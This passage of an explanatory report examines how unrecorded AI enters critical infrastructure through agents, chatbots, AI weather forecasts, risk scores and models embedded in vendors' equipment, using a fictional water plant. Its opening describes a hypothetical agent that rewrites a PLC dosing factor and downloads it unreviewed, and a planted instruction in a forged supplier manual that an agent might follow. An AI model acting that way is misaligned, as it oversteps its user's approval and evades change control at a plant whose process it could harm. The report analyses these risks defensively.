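A person using an ordinary chatbot has to enter its answer into the control system herself, which gives her a chance to think about it. An AI agent can remove that step. Suppose the engineer at the water plant has an agent on her laptop and is logged in to the PLC's engineering tool. She asks the agent to stop the lye pump from repeatedly speeding up and slowing down. The agent opens the control program, decides that the loop reacts too strongly, and changes the factor 20 in the dosing formula to 10. It then downloads the new version to the PLC, which accepts the change as hers.

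The agent's change might be right, but the engineer may not have read it, and the plant's management-of-change process never began because nobody submitted a request. Many agents ask for approval before they act, which restores a check as long as the engineer reads the requests. She is less likely to do so after thirty harmless ones.

The engineer chooses which file to give a chatbot, but an agent may open any file her session can reach and send its contents to the company that runs the model. The agent may also read instructions that somebody else has planted, an attack called prompt injection, which CISA lists among the risks specific to AI. For example, a manual downloaded from a forged supplier website could contain a hidden instruction to change a setting, and the agent might follow it.

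CISA urges caution with AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. It also recommends logging the AI's identity separately from any user's. This works if the utility has installed the agent and given it its own account, but not if the agent uses the engineer's account. To guard against unknown agents, the utility could make ordinary engineering sessions read-only and require a separate login for program downloads. Many PLCs also have a physical key switch that can block these downloads, although it may not block a new set point.

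Some researchers are building agents specifically for control rooms. *OperAItor* (2026) is a framework for AI operator agents in chemical plants. *NuHF Claw* (2026) presents a prototype for nuclear control rooms. A separate layer calculates risks and limits what the agent may recommend, and the operator makes the final decision. The developers say the prototype still needs extensive validation. An agent that an engineer installs on her own laptop has no separate layer limiting its recommendations unless someone adds one.

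### The case for asking a chatbot

A ban on chatbots also has drawbacks. A small utility may have one operator on shift and an integrator who doesn't answer the phone at night, so without a chatbot the operator may have to guess. Staff at larger organisations have too much to read. Choi, Jain and colleagues (2024) point out in *eGridGPT* that the North American reliability standards for the power grid run to 1,926 pages. Regional and company rules bring the total to several thousand pages, which grid operators sometimes have to consult within minutes. A language model could find the relevant passage, which the operator could then read in the original.

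The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study became more accurate, which suggests that advice can help more often than it hurts. But *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises one randomised trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, and another in which physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer.

Models can do more when they get plant data directly. In *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025), researchers gave GPT-4o a reactor testbed's sensor values and operating limits, such as 80°C for the coolant loops. The model flagged negative flow rates and reversed temperatures. Detecting reversed temperatures requires comparing sensors. A similar comparison would have exposed the dirty pH sensor at the water plant, but the chatbot on the phone was given only one of the two readings.

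### Approved control-room assistants

An organisation can build that access into an approved assistant. eGridGPT, a design from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, is meant to help grid operators by searching the procedures, suggesting actions, testing them on a digital twin (a physics-based simulation of the grid) and recommending the best one. The operator then decides, because eGridGPT can't carry out its suggestions or take legal responsibility for them. Choi and colleagues also outline a low-budget version that small utilities could run on their own premises without sending their data elsewhere.

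| | Chatbot on a private phone | Agent in an engineer's session | eGridGPT, as designed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant information | What the user types or uploads | Whatever the session can open | Utility procedures, data and grid models |
| Test before action | Only if the user thinks of one | Only if the user or utility requires one | Simulation on a digital twin |
| Who acts | The user | The agent | The operator |

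When Choi and colleagues published the design in May 2024, they had tested only a small part of it, using a language model to match equipment names in the real-time grid model with those in the planning model. This is useful because the names often differ, but it provides little evidence of how well the language model would advise operators during an emergency. A simulation also misses whatever its model leaves out or gets wrong. If the digital twin of the water plant were still set for the weaker lye, a dose twice as strong as intended would pass the check.

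Engineers at Argonne National Laboratory rely less on the language model. According to Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems*, their system for nuclear plants uses a separate diagnostic tool to find faults from plant data and physics-based models. The language model helps present the results clearly. It could still describe a fault badly, but it doesn't have to find the fault from an operator's description.

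Approved assistants may also make wrong advice harder to resist. Participants in the nuclear exercise wanted AI systems to "show their working" with justifications that an auditor can check. Such justifications should help a regulator who has time to read them, but in Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians were much more likely to abandon a correct answer when a citation seemed to support the wrong one. A control-room assistant that cites the plant's own procedures would need to be tested for this effect by giving operators some deliberately wrong advice.

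### The warning on safety decisions

In non-binding guidance published in December 2025, CISA and eight other agencies warned that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". The guidance cites the risks that AI may invent answers and may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently. If "make" is read narrowly, the warning covers a language model that shuts down a pump by itself, but not an operator who asks one for advice. The guidance says elsewhere that language models can help infrastructure organisations by "enhancing decision-making".

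The broader reading seems closer to the reasoning behind the warning. The same table lists unsafe operating conditions as a possible result of giving decision-makers false information, as happened in the fictional control room, where a human made the decision. Bye's argument also supports the broader reading. He writes that an AI developer may be satisfied with correct answers 94 per cent of the time, but nuclear process control requires failure rates of around one in a million. A wrong answer isn't yet a plant failure, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the operator's checking would still have to make up an enormous difference.

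The International Society of Automation (2025) has proposed "bright-line criteria" for acceptable uses of AI in industrial control systems, with a focus on energy. For chatbots, one workable line might depend on what the operator asks. Bye asks whether a language model should present a final diagnosis or only help operators explore possible causes. A utility could let its operators ask a chatbot what might make a pH reading fall, but forbid them to ask what dose to set. The chatbot would very probably list a dirty sensor as a possible cause, which the operator could then check.

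## AI-generated forecasts, alerts and reports that feed decisions

A grid planner who receives a temperature forecast, or a maintenance manager who receives a list of high-risk transformers, may not know that AI produced it, unlike an operator who asks a chatbot for help. The forecast or list may come from a familiar supplier with no mention of AI. This can happen without any concealment, because people who pass on such information rarely have a reason to explain how someone else produced it.

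AI forecasts can also make infrastructure safer, since some are more accurate than conventional ones. The best evidence of both the benefits and the risks comes from weather forecasting.

### From a weather model to a generator schedule

Electricity demand depends heavily on temperature, because people heat and cool their homes. Grid operators use weather forecasts to produce a load forecast, an estimate of how much electricity customers will use. They use it to plan, usually a day ahead, which generators should run. Some power stations need many hours to start, so they can't help meet a peak that the operator notices only a few hours beforehand.

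Conventional weather models calculate the motion of the atmosphere from physical equations, while AI models learn from decades of past weather how one state tends to follow another. At least two major forecasting centres now run AI models as part of their regular service. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) introduced a model that makes a single forecast in February 2025. In July it added an ensemble, which ECMWF (2025) describes as 51 slightly different forecasts that together show the range of possible weather. Both run alongside its physics-based system. NOAA, in the US, followed in December 2025 and now has an AI model, an AI ensemble and a hybrid ensemble that combines AI with physics.

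These forecasts spread quickly. On the first full day of its single-forecast model, ECMWF sent 130 gigabytes of data to 46 remote sites, and it also publishes the forecasts as open data. NSF Unidata, a US data service for researchers, redistributes NOAA's. The weather company Meteomatics sells access to the ECMWF ensemble and aimed its announcement at energy traders (Narindal-Aoki, 2025, *ECMWF’s AIFS-ENS Model Now Available via Meteomatics API and MetX*). According to Finney (2026), in *Comparing AI and NWP operational forecasts for the energy sector*, energy users entered the winter of 2025/26 wondering whether AI would predict cold spells earlier or more reliably than physics-based models.

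Energy companies are at least looking at AI weather forecasts, but it is hard to find a named grid operator that schedules generators from them. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) lists the machine-learning tools already in use at the operator, which manages 90 per cent of the Texas load. They include forecasts of how much charge the state's batteries hold and how much power large flexible customers will draw, but no weather model. These tools are formal deployments, and AI output inside a purchased weather forecast would not necessarily appear in such a list. Suppliers can also provide more than weather forecasts. Utility Dive reports that the forecasting company Amperon has used machine learning for weather, demand and market prices since 2018.

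AI reaches a grid operator indirectly when a supplier adds AI output to a forecast the operator already buys. An AI weather model that the operator knowingly adopted would be a formal deployment.

### A forecast that is two degrees too low

On a hot afternoon in a hypothetical power grid, each extra degree adds 800 megawatts (MW) of air-conditioning demand. The operator has 1,200 MW of reserve generating capacity it can call on at short notice. It has planned for 34°C, but the temperature reaches 36°C.

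`Demand above plan = 2 degrees × 800 MW per degree = 1,600 MW`

`Still to find = 1,600 MW - 1,200 MW = 400 MW`

The operator might import the 400 MW from a neighbouring grid or pay factories to shut down for a few hours. If neither is possible, it has to disconnect some customers. It has also used up its reserves, so the failure of one power station would now make things much worse.

A physics-based model could also be two degrees off, and grid operators have several ways of coping with such errors, including blending forecasts from different sources. Suppose three suppliers predict 34, 35.5 and 36.5°C. The average is about 35.3°C, which is 0.7 degrees too low, and demand exceeds the plan by about 530 MW. The reserves cover that easily. Blending can also combine the strengths of different methods. In initial testing, NOAA's hybrid ensemble consistently beat both the AI-only and the physics-only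 ensembles, according to ForecastWatch's *NOAA Launches New Suite of Weather Models* (2026).

Updating a forecast also helps. *Combining Weather Forecast Aggregation and State-Space Models* (2026) describes a national load forecast for France that uses three significantly different weather forecasts. The method first predicts demand 24 hours ahead, then corrects the prediction with the latest actual demand. On the invented grid, an operator who sees demand climbing above the plan by late morning might start 700 MW of gas turbines before the peak, leaving 900 MW for the reserves to cover.

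The operator can also hold more reserves on risky days. Its 1,200 MW of reserves covers an error of 1.5 degrees. If 5 of the 51 forecasts in an ensemble reach 36°C, the planner sees roughly a one-in-ten chance of trouble and can arrange another 400 MW the day before. This only works if the ensemble includes such a hot afternoon, so its record of predicting extremes is important.

### Accuracy on ordinary days and in extremes

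AI forecasts now do very well on ordinary measures. NOAA (2026) found that the first version of its AI model predicted large-scale pressure patterns significantly better than its conventional model and had a smaller temperature bias over the contiguous United States. ECMWF (2025) reports gains of up to 20 per cent for its AI ensemble on many measures, including surface temperature. Both agencies are assessing their own products, and 20 per cent is the best case. Still, if the error on the invented grid shrank by 20 per cent, from 2 to 1.6 degrees, the operator would need only 80 MW beyond its reserves instead of 400.

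A forecasting model that is more accurate on average may still be no better on the hottest afternoon of the year. Developers often train single-forecast AI models to minimize average squared error. If 34°C and 38°C are equally likely, the forecast that minimizes this error is 36°C, which is two degrees too low if the temperature reaches 38°C. An ensemble of forecasts avoids this problem if it includes both possibilities.

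*Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 73 peer-reviewed papers and concluded that AI models mostly beat physics-based ones on temperature extremes of a kind present in the training data. Physics-based models did better on record-breaking events, where AI models underestimated both how often records fell and by how much. But the evidence on records is narrow, and the review excluded preprints, including two recent tests of AI ensembles.

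In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) counted how often a record temperature in 2022 exceeded every forecast in the ensemble, which would have left a planner relying on the ensemble alone with no warning of the record. Records exceeded every forecast in 39 to 45 per cent of cases with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, depending on how far ahead the forecast was made, but only 9 to 17 per cent with Google's WeatherNext 2. A standard statistical correction reduced the physics-based figure to between 9 and 16 per cent. The AI ensembles still scored better overall, but a utility that already corrects its forecasts would gain less from switching to AI than the uncorrected figures suggest.

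*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq et al., 2026) tested four AI ensembles on the same year. All four beat the physics-based ensemble on heat and cold records when scored against ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather. The results for wind were mixed, and one model was consistently worse. When scored against ECMWF's own operational analysis instead, three of the four models generally lost their advantage at the threshold for a heat record, though most regained it for more extreme heat.

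Their breakdown of the scores shows that, in forecasts two days ahead, about 99 per cent of WeatherNext 2's improvement on heat records came from occasions when no record occurred. It was better mainly because it gave less weight to records that never came. That saves a grid operator money but doesn't help when a record does occur. Both tests cover only one year, and Van Velthoven and colleagues' most extreme heat category contains just 28 readings, some of which may belong to the same heatwave.

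Results for individual events are also mixed. For the freeze that hit Texas in February 2021, Messori and colleagues cite one study in which an AI model matched the conventional US model a day ahead but did worse seven days ahead. Another study of the same storm found that two other AI models outperformed ECMWF's physics-based model at several lead times.

Errors can also go in the safer direction. Landsberg (2025), in *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate*, found that AI weather models forecast northern winters over land as too cold, especially at the hottest temperatures, which suggests that their training data included too little modern heat. In winter, this bias would lead operators of a grid with electric heating to plan for too much demand. A similar bias in summer would produce the shortage in the invented example.

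Which forecast is more useful also depends on how the cost of protection compares with the possible loss. Messori and colleagues describe an analysis of ECMWF's forecasts of extreme temperature and wind. The physics-based model caught more extremes, so it was worth more where protection is cheap compared with the possible loss. The AI model raised fewer false alarms and was worth more where protection is expensive. Extra reserves for one afternoon usually cost far less than disconnecting a city, which is a good reason to keep a physics-based forecast in the blend.

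### Risk scores and alerts

A good weather forecast can still lead to a bad decision if the next model in the chain uses it badly. *Forecast lead time and the timing of crew deployment* (2026) examines utilities that must decide days before a storm how many repair crews to request. The crews can cost tens of millions of dollars a day for a large storm. The paper notes that researchers have studied how accurately AI forecasts the weather much more than how well those forecasts work as an input for predicting a storm's impacts.

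Maintenance scores have a similar weakness, because the manager sees the ranking but not what went into it. Suppose a contractor uses AI to score 1,000 transformers, of which 10 will fail within a year. The model flags 9 of the 10, but also about 50 healthy ones (5 per cent). Only 9 of the 59 flagged transformers, roughly 15 per cent, will fail within the year. The list is still very useful, since inspecting 59 transformers at random would find fewer than one of the ten on average.

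A utility manager might use a model's risk scores to plan transformer inspections. A faulty transformer could get a low score, perhaps because its temperature sensor stopped reporting and the model treated the missing readings as normal. If the manager uses the scores only to add inspections, the utility is no worse off than before. But if he also uses low scores to postpone routine inspections, he removes a check that might have found the fault. Whether he knows what a low score means matters more here than whether AI produced it.

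Vendors already offer utilities many such tools. An executive at the software company Neara says AI helps utilities identify wildfire risks across their networks by assessing more variables than a person could, according to Utility Dive. This is a vendor's claim, given without an error rate, and utilities may wait longer to cut trees near a power line that the software ranks as safe.

In cyber response, an AI-written summary can mislead by leaving something out. Suppose a water utility finds an intruder on its office network. Its security contractor's software summarises the alerts and reports no sign of the intruder in the control system. This is true of the logs the software received, but the contractor doesn't collect logs from the control system. The duty manager concludes that the control system is safe and leaves it connected to the office network. A false alarm could also do harm,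 for example if the manager cut the connection during a storm and operators lost remote control of a pumping station.

Industrial Cyber considers this influence a more immediate concern than autonomous control, because operators already receive AI alerts, scores and recommendations produced with limited operational context. Some of Takepoint's respondents already use AI for incident response, but little public evidence shows how often the summaries it produces are wrong.

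AI alerts can also catch errors that people miss. ERCOT found that most pricing anomalies in its real-time market came from wrong input data, and that some could go undetected for more than six months under its existing rule-based checks. It is developing an AI tool to detect them, and says early results show faster, more efficient diagnosis.

### Engineering and safety studies

Utilities also act on documents such as flood assessments, equipment specifications and hazard studies, which they often buy from consultants. A consultant can use a language model to summarise old inspection reports, fill in a hazard table or draft the text. Utility Dive reports that the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California uses generative AI trained to the nuclear regulator's standards. It also quotes an executive at the chipmaker NVIDIA who suggests that utilities load past studies and rate cases into a model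 and use the answers when writing regulatory filings. Neither example involves a reported error.

The fictional water plant shows how one could enter a safety study. A consultant estimates that a control fault will cause a lye overdose once in ten years, and that the high-pH cut-off will fail to stop it one time in ten:

`0.1 overdoses per year × 0.1 = 0.01 per year, or once in 100 years`

The multiplication is valid only if the cut-off works independently of the pump control, but here both rely on the same averaged pH reading. If that reading causes the overdose, the cut-off cannot be counted on to stop it, so the estimated frequency stays at once in ten years. A model drafting the hazard table from a typical plant description could easily list the cut-off as an independent safeguard, as could a hurried human consultant. The study would then make the overdose look ten times rarer than it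 is, and the utility might decide that it doesn't need a separate safety system. To catch the mistake, the person who signs the study has to check the control program or ask someone who knows it.

The best-known documented errors come from outside critical infrastructure. In October 2025 the Associated Press reported that Deloitte would refund part of its fee for a A$440,000 report to the Australian government that contained an invented quotation from a court judgment and references to nonexistent research. A corrected version disclosed the use of generative AI. The report was about a computer system for penalising welfare recipients, so the case is only analogous.

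The Independent, a news site in Newfoundland and Labrador, reported in November 2025 that a Deloitte plan for the Canadian province's health workforce cited papers that appeared not to exist. Deloitte said it had used AI selectively to support a small number of citations, and stood by its recommendations. Hospitals are critical infrastructure, but a staffing plan is not an engineering or safety study. There seems to be no public case of an AI error in such a study for a power grid or waterworks.

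That may mean such errors are rare, or that they are harder to notice. Outsiders could check the references in both Deloitte reports because the governments had published them. A hazard study usually stays inside the company, and checking whether a safeguard is independent takes much more work than looking up a title.

### How the AI origin gets lost

NCEP's *AIGFS Operational Verification*, a public page from NOAA's modelling centre, states that the agency's AI weather model builds on GraphCast, which Google DeepMind had already trained. A weather company might blend the model's output with other forecasts and sell the result under its own name. A utility's load forecaster would then import a column headed "temperature", and the control room would receive a curve of expected demand. Everyone would have described their own product truthfully, but the utility's planner could no longer tell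 that AI had contributed to the demand forecast.

Scores and reports also lose their origin and assumptions as people copy them. A technician enters the contractor's transformer scores in the maintenance system, in the same priority field as human inspectors' ratings, and a year later nobody can tell which are which. The consultant's once-in-100-years estimate is copied from the hazard study into a budget request and then into a summary for the regulator, which no longer mentions that the estimate assumes independence. Later authors may cite the regulator's file as the source, which makes the number look better established than it originally was.

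Not knowing which model produced a forecast matters when that model changes. On 27 July 2026 NOAA upgraded its AI model, partly to reduce the blurring of forecasts at longer lead times. The National Weather Service notice *Implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Global Forecast System (AIGFS) upgrade (v1.1)* (2026) carries a time of 3.20 pm in Washington, more than seven hours after the nominal start of the first upgraded run. A utility that had learned to add a degree to the old forecasts on hot days might now add too much. Upgrades to physics-based models can cause the same problem, but a planner who doesn't know which model produced the temperature forecasts has no reason to read the notice.

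Planners also find it harder to know whether the forecasts they blend are independent. On the invented grid, suppose the supplier that predicted 35.5°C switches to the same AI model as the one that predicted 34°C. The planner still sees three company names, but the forecasts are now 34, 34 and 36.5°C. Their average is almost 1.2 degrees too low, and demand exceeds the plan by about 930 MW instead of 530 MW. The reserves still cover the shortfall, with about 270 MW left in case a power station fails.

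## AI models built into vendors' equipment and software

An AI model inside a device can change a process without anybody reading its output, whereas a weather forecast affects the grid only when a planner acts on it. The device may also look just like the one it replaced.

### How a trained model reaches a plant

The manufacturer trains the model before selling the equipment. For the fictional water plant's new pH analyser, it collected readings from many rivers and labelled each one as real or as noise. It then adjusted the numbers inside a small neural network until the network's answers mostly matched the labels, and copied those numbers into the firmware. The network no longer learns once it is at the plant. Every second, it applies a fixed series of calculations to the last 60 readings to produce a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the newest reading is to be noise. If the score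 is above 0.5, the analyser discards the reading and repeats the last good value.

A plant can also acquire a model without buying a new device, because a firmware update can add one to an analyser installed years ago. Or the model may run on the supplier's servers, in which case the plant's sensors send their data over the internet and the results come back to a screen or phone.

Exposure depends mostly on how the output is used. A warning about a worn bearing has no effect until somebody reads it, but the analyser's score determines which pH value the PLC receives, so it can change the lye dose within about a second. If a manager asked whether the AI controls anything, the manufacturer might truthfully say no, because the analyser only measures.

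### Four products

An inverter converts the direct current from solar panels into alternating current for the grid. A loose connector on the panel side can cause an electric arc and start a fire, so some inverters monitor the current for arcs. Conventional detectors rely on thresholds that engineers set largely from experience. Huawei's *Technical White Paper on Intelligent DC Arc Detection (AFCI) for PV Systems*, published with the China General Certification Center, describes a neural network trained in advance to distinguish arcs from electrical noise. The inverter shuts down if the network detects an arc. According to Huawei's *SUN2000-(50KTL-ZHM3, 50KTL-M3, 50KTL-BRM3) User Manual*, arc detection is on by default, and the owner can turn it off in an app. After five alarms within 24 hours, the inverter locks until somebody clears the alarm by hand.

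Some power stations use aeroderivative gas turbines, which are based on aircraft engines. According to GE Digital, an expert normally adjusts a gas turbine's flame temperatures and fuel splits by hand each season, which may take a few days. GE Vernova's customer webinar *Reduce Acoustics, Emissions, and Fuel Spend with Automated Aeroderivative Gas Turbine Tuning* describes software that makes such adjustments continuously. The software's neural networks respond to air temperature, fuel properties and wear, and it sends new adjustments to the turbine's control system every two seconds. Staff can switch it off with a button. GE Vernova says the software can't harm the turbine because the control system enforces its own safety limits. Those limits should prevent dangerous settings, but a poor adjustment within them could presumably still waste fuel or raise emissions.

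Siemens' *Artificial Intelligence for Simatic* (2018) announced an add-on module with an AI chip for one of the company's PLCs. The module's function depends on the trained network supplied on an SD card. The network can evaluate video, sound or data from the controller, and Siemens suggested using it for quality checks and for picking up and placing objects. An integrator could also load a network that classifies pH readings. The PLC program would then determine whether the result raises an alarm or changes the speed of a pump. A parts list would show the module and the memory card, but not which network was on the card.

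The last product, Amazon Monitron, only informs staff. According to AWS's *What is Amazon Monitron?*, the customer gets vibration and temperature sensors, and gateways that send the readings to Amazon's cloud. A model there checks the readings for signs that a machine may fail, and the service notifies the customer.

| Product | What goes in | What comes out | Effect on the process | Switching it off |
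|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei arc detector | Electrical signal from the solar panels | Arc or no arc | Shuts down the inverter | Setting in an app |
| GE Vernova tuning software | Air temperature, fuel properties, wear | Combustion adjustments | Changes turbine settings every two seconds | On-off button |
| Siemens PLC module | Video, sound or controller data | Depends on the network | Depends on the PLC program | By changing the PLC program |
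| Amazon Monitron | Vibration and temperature | Warning of a possible failure | None until staff act | The machine runs without it |

### Old methods with a new label

Some of what suppliers now sell as AI has been in use for years, and some of it doesn't involve a trained model. GE Vernova says it has used neural networks for more than 25 years, starting with coal combustion, and has over 200 installations worldwide. Its customers ask how mature the technology is because the press mostly covers AI agents.

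CISA and its partner agencies count traditional statistical modelling as an AI technique. They also classify ladder logic routines and some safety instrumented systems as AI that doesn't use machine learning. By that definition, nearly every plant with a PLC has had AI for decades. The agencies therefore concentrate on machine learning, language models and agents, which they believe pose more complex safety and security problems.

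Suppose the water plant's old pH analyser rejected any reading more than three standard deviations from the recent average. If the average was 7.6 and the standard deviation 0.05, it accepted readings from 7.45 to 7.75. The vendor could start marketing this rule as "AI noise rejection" without changing the firmware, and the plant's exposure would stay the same.

Like the neural network, the rule could fail after a storm, because a true reading of 7.3 would fall outside its limits. However, a technician can predict the rule's failure with a pocket calculator. The neural network might accept or reject 7.3 depending on the 59 readings before it, so the technician would have to test it to find out. When considering indirect routes, it therefore makes sense to count only the analyser with the neural network as having an embedded model.

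### What the agencies observed about suppliers

CISA and its partners noted in their December 2025 guidance that some OT devices with built-in AI may need an internet connection to work. Many plants deliberately keep such devices off the internet, so an engineer who installs a new analyser and finds that half its functions don't work offline may be tempted to open a connection for it.

The agencies also said that suppliers' devices increasingly include AI for operators, such as models that predict how a power grid's frequency will change. The agencies expect more sophisticated "intelligent devices" with AI for engineering and for modifying control. Such a device could change the control program itself, whereas an analyser that discards a reading affects one input to the program.

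The guidance names no products and gives no figures, so readers can't tell from it what share of new devices contain a model. Several security and networking suppliers that know the market, including Cisco and Nozomi Networks, contributed to it. The agencies also warned that suppliers' lack of transparency could hide functions that connect to outside systems or alter engineers' normal workflows, and they want operators to demand these details in their contracts.

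### When the process changes

A model can drift, or lose accuracy, without anyone modifying it. CISA and its partners note that changes to a production process can affect a model's performance.

At the fictional water plant, drift could begin when the utility switches to lye of twice the strength. In the analyser's training data, the true pH rarely changed by more than 0.1 a minute, so the model has in effect learned to treat faster changes as noise. With the old lye, the pH rose by about 0.08 a minute when the dosing pump corrected a low reading. With the stronger lye, the same correction raises it by about 0.16 a minute, which the model could treat as noise even though the change is real.

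One morning the pH falls to 7.5, and the PLC runs the pump at 46 per cent. As the pH recovers, the model treats the rapid rise as noise, and the analyser keeps reporting 7.5. After three minutes the true pH is about 8.0. The dosing formula would have slowed the pump to 36 per cent, but the PLC is still using 7.5 and keeps it at 46. The high-pH cut-off uses the same value, so it doesn't act either. The purchasing department had no reason to think that a stronger chemical would affect a measuring instrument.

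An alarm that goes off when a reading stays exactly the same for several minutes might catch the problem before the next hand sample does. Adding one costs almost nothing, but somebody has to know that the analyser can repeat old values.

Drift isn't inevitable, as a Japanese chemical plant shows. Yokogawa (2023), an automation supplier, and its customer ENEOS Materials reported on an AI model that controlled a distillation column, which separates liquids by their boiling points. Experienced staff had previously adjusted the column's valves by hand because conventional methods couldn't control it. The model first ran the column for 35 consecutive days in early 2022. The companies then modified the plant during a maintenance shutdown and continued the test with the same model for almost a year. They observed no problems, although outside temperatures varied by about 40°C. The model is still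 in use, according to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*.

This is good evidence that a well-designed model can tolerate a fair amount of change. But the account comes from the supplier and its customer, covers one column, and does not describe the modifications. They were also running a field test, so they presumably watched the column more closely than a small waterworks watches its pH analyser.

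To deal with drift, GE Vernova's software keeps monitoring how the turbine runs, rebuilds its models when conditions have changed enough, and applies the new ones. After a major hardware change, a human tuner still has to update the basic combustion schedule the software relies on.

### When an update changes the model

An update may replace the model while the plant's records show only that the analyser's firmware went from version 2.3 to 2.4. Suppose the manufacturer retrained the model for version 2.4, which wrongly rejects 1 true reading in 1,000 across its test sites, down from 2 with version 2.3. The release note accurately describes this as "improved noise handling". But most of the new training data came from plants on lakes, where the water changes slowly, and on the fictional plant's river the new version wrongly rejects 10 true readings in 1,000, usually in clusters after storms.

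Ordinary firmware updates can also change a device's behaviour without warning, but a programmer who rewrites a rule can usually say what the new rule does. Retraining a model can change thousands of numbers at once, and the manufacturer knows the effect mainly from its own tests, which may not include a river like this one. When NOAA upgraded its AI weather model, it at least published a notice that forecasters could read.

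GE Vernova's tuning software rebuilds its models without human intervention, so a new model may not even come with a new version number. A year after installation, the turbine may be running on a model that nobody at the power station has tested or approved. The station can still check whether the software helps by comparing the turbine's emissions with the software off and on under equal conditions, as GE Vernova says staff did at one customer's site. Repeating this test every few months would be a reasonable substitute for reviewing each new model.

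It can be hard to find out whether an installed model changes. In a flyer, Huawei (2020) claims that the inverter "keeps self-learning" new features of arcs. Huawei makes a similar claim in the white paper, but the diagram there shows a classifier that the company has trained in advance. A buyer could take this to mean that the model keeps learning in the installed inverter, or that Huawei improves it in its laboratory and sends it out as an update.

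The water utility could protect itself by storing the analyser's raw readings next to the filtered ones. Before installing version 2.4, it could then run the readings from last year's worst storm through the new model and compare the results. This works only if the manufacturer makes the raw readings available and offers a way to test the update.

### When the remote service ends

If a model runs on a supplier's servers, a plant can lose it even though all the plant's own equipment still works. Microsoft told customers in *AI Services Anomaly Detector will be retired on 1 October 2026* that their applications could no longer use the service after that date. AWS set 7 October 2026 as the retirement date for Amazon Lookout for Equipment, which analyses sensor data from industrial machines for abnormal behaviour. According to AWS's *Preserve access and explore alternatives for Amazon Lookout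 for Equipment*, the service stopped accepting new customers a year before that date.

Neither retirement should stop a pump, because these services detect problems but don't control anything. The danger is that a utility may not notice that its monitoring has ended. Suppose a contractor built the water utility's maintenance dashboard on one of these services and has since gone out of business. The retirement notices go to the contractor's old email address. When the service ends, the dashboard shows no warnings, just as it would if every bearing were in good condition. If the utility stopped its monthly vibration checks when it got the dashboard, nobody is now checking for worn bearings.

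A customer who receives the notice has time to act, typically 12 months for AWS services, according to AWS's *Services in Sunset*. AWS also offers scripts for moving Lookout for Equipment models to another of its products, and Microsoft's *Anomaly Detector* explains that Microsoft published the detector's algorithms as open source. But a year is short for an industrial plant. Brockway's *We've Seen This Movie* (2026) mentions OT equipment with twenty-year lifecycles, so a pump could outlast several of the services that monitor it.

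Models that run on site avoid this problem. GE Vernova hosts its tuning software at the power station because the software has to communicate with the control system every two seconds. GE also has a connection to the server for monitoring, particularly in the early learning phase, but the customer can unplug this connection. CISA and its partners advise operators to ask whether a supplier's AI can work on the premises or without continuous internet access.

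### Is a purchased model formally deployed?

One could object that embedded models are not an indirect route, because the utility formally deployed the analyser that contains the model. It chose the analyser, approved the order, tested the device on arrival and entered it in the asset register.

Customers for some products know that they are buying AI. ENEOS Materials announced that it had officially adopted an AI to control its column. When Yokogawa (2023) launched the same technology as a commercial service, customers needed access to a learning service, a software package for putting AI models on the controller, and a licence to run them, so they would have known that AI was involved. GE Vernova's customers also know that its tuning software uses AI, because that is its main selling point.

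The inverters are a better example of an indirect route. Huawei's flyer advertises the arc detector as "AI Boost AFCI" and lists the small L1 series among the supported models. The description of the function in Huawei's *SUN2000-(2KTL-6KTL)-L1 User Manual* covers arcs, fires, a US safety standard and the off switch, but it doesn't use the term AI, and neither does the description in the 50KTL manual. A buyer who saw the flyer may know about the neural network, but the engineer who fills in the asset register probably works from the manual and writes "inverter". The model is then missing from the utility's AI inventory, even though the utility has approved and recorded the equipment.

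For the arc detector, the missing label probably does little harm. The engineer mainly needs to know that the inverter may shut itself down and how to restart it, and the manual covers both. The missing label matters more for the pH analyser. If the operators think it is a plain sensor, they will look for the cause of a wrong dose in the pump or the PLC program, and nobody will ask whether stronger lye could make the analyser misread.

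Suppliers can also test an AI model built for one narrow task more thoroughly than anyone can test the general chatbot an engineer might use, because the chatbot's users can ask it anything. An arc detector only has to detect arcs, so a laboratory can create them and measure how fast the inverter reacts. The US standard UL 1699B requires the inverter to stop an arc within 2.5 seconds. Huawei's white paper reports that its inverters met a stricter grade, with a limit of half a second. Sungrow's *Tested and Proven* (2024) describes tests of a rival AI detector, which took 1.2 seconds with a 450-metre cable.

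The tests deserve some caution because Huawei commissioned the evaluation and helped write the specification that defines the stricter grade. The white paper also claims that its method "completely" avoids false and missed alarms, while the flyer gives an accuracy of 99.9 per cent. Still, a timed arc test is much better evidence than most users have for AI-written code.

A supplier can also learn from all its customers. Huawei had shipped 25,000 of these inverters to 54 countries by May 2020, so a weakness found on one roof can lead to a correction for every owner, although a bad update could spread the same way. Unlike the engineer who pasted in the averaging routine, the fictional utility's technician has a manufacturer to contact. If the technician noticed and reported the frozen reading of 7.5, the manufacturer could retrain the model with data from plants that use stronger lye.

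## How much exposure unrecorded use adds

Unrecorded AI use adds exposure only where it does worse than what the plant would have done without it. Without a chatbot, the engineer at the fictional water plant would have written the averaging routine herself or called the integrator, and either of them might also have made a mistake. The added exposure is therefore the number of faults with AI minus the number without it.

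### Counting faults with and without AI

A simple formula gives the number of faults that reach a running process through AI:

`Faults reaching operation per year = N × a × e × (1 − d)`

N is the number of changes or decisions in a year, and a is the share of them that AI has shaped. Of those AI has shaped, e is the share that contain a hazardous fault, meaning one that could harm the process. d is the share of these faults that people or tests catch in time.

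The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a group of waterworks makes 1,000 changes a year to its control programs, and its engineers draft 30 per cent of them with AI. Five per cent of the AI drafts contain a hazardous fault, and checks catch 95 per cent of those faults.

`1,000 × 0.30 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.75 faults a year`

If people had written the same 300 changes and made a hazardous mistake in 3 per cent of them, the result would have been:

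`300 × 0.03 × 0.05 = 0.45 faults a year`

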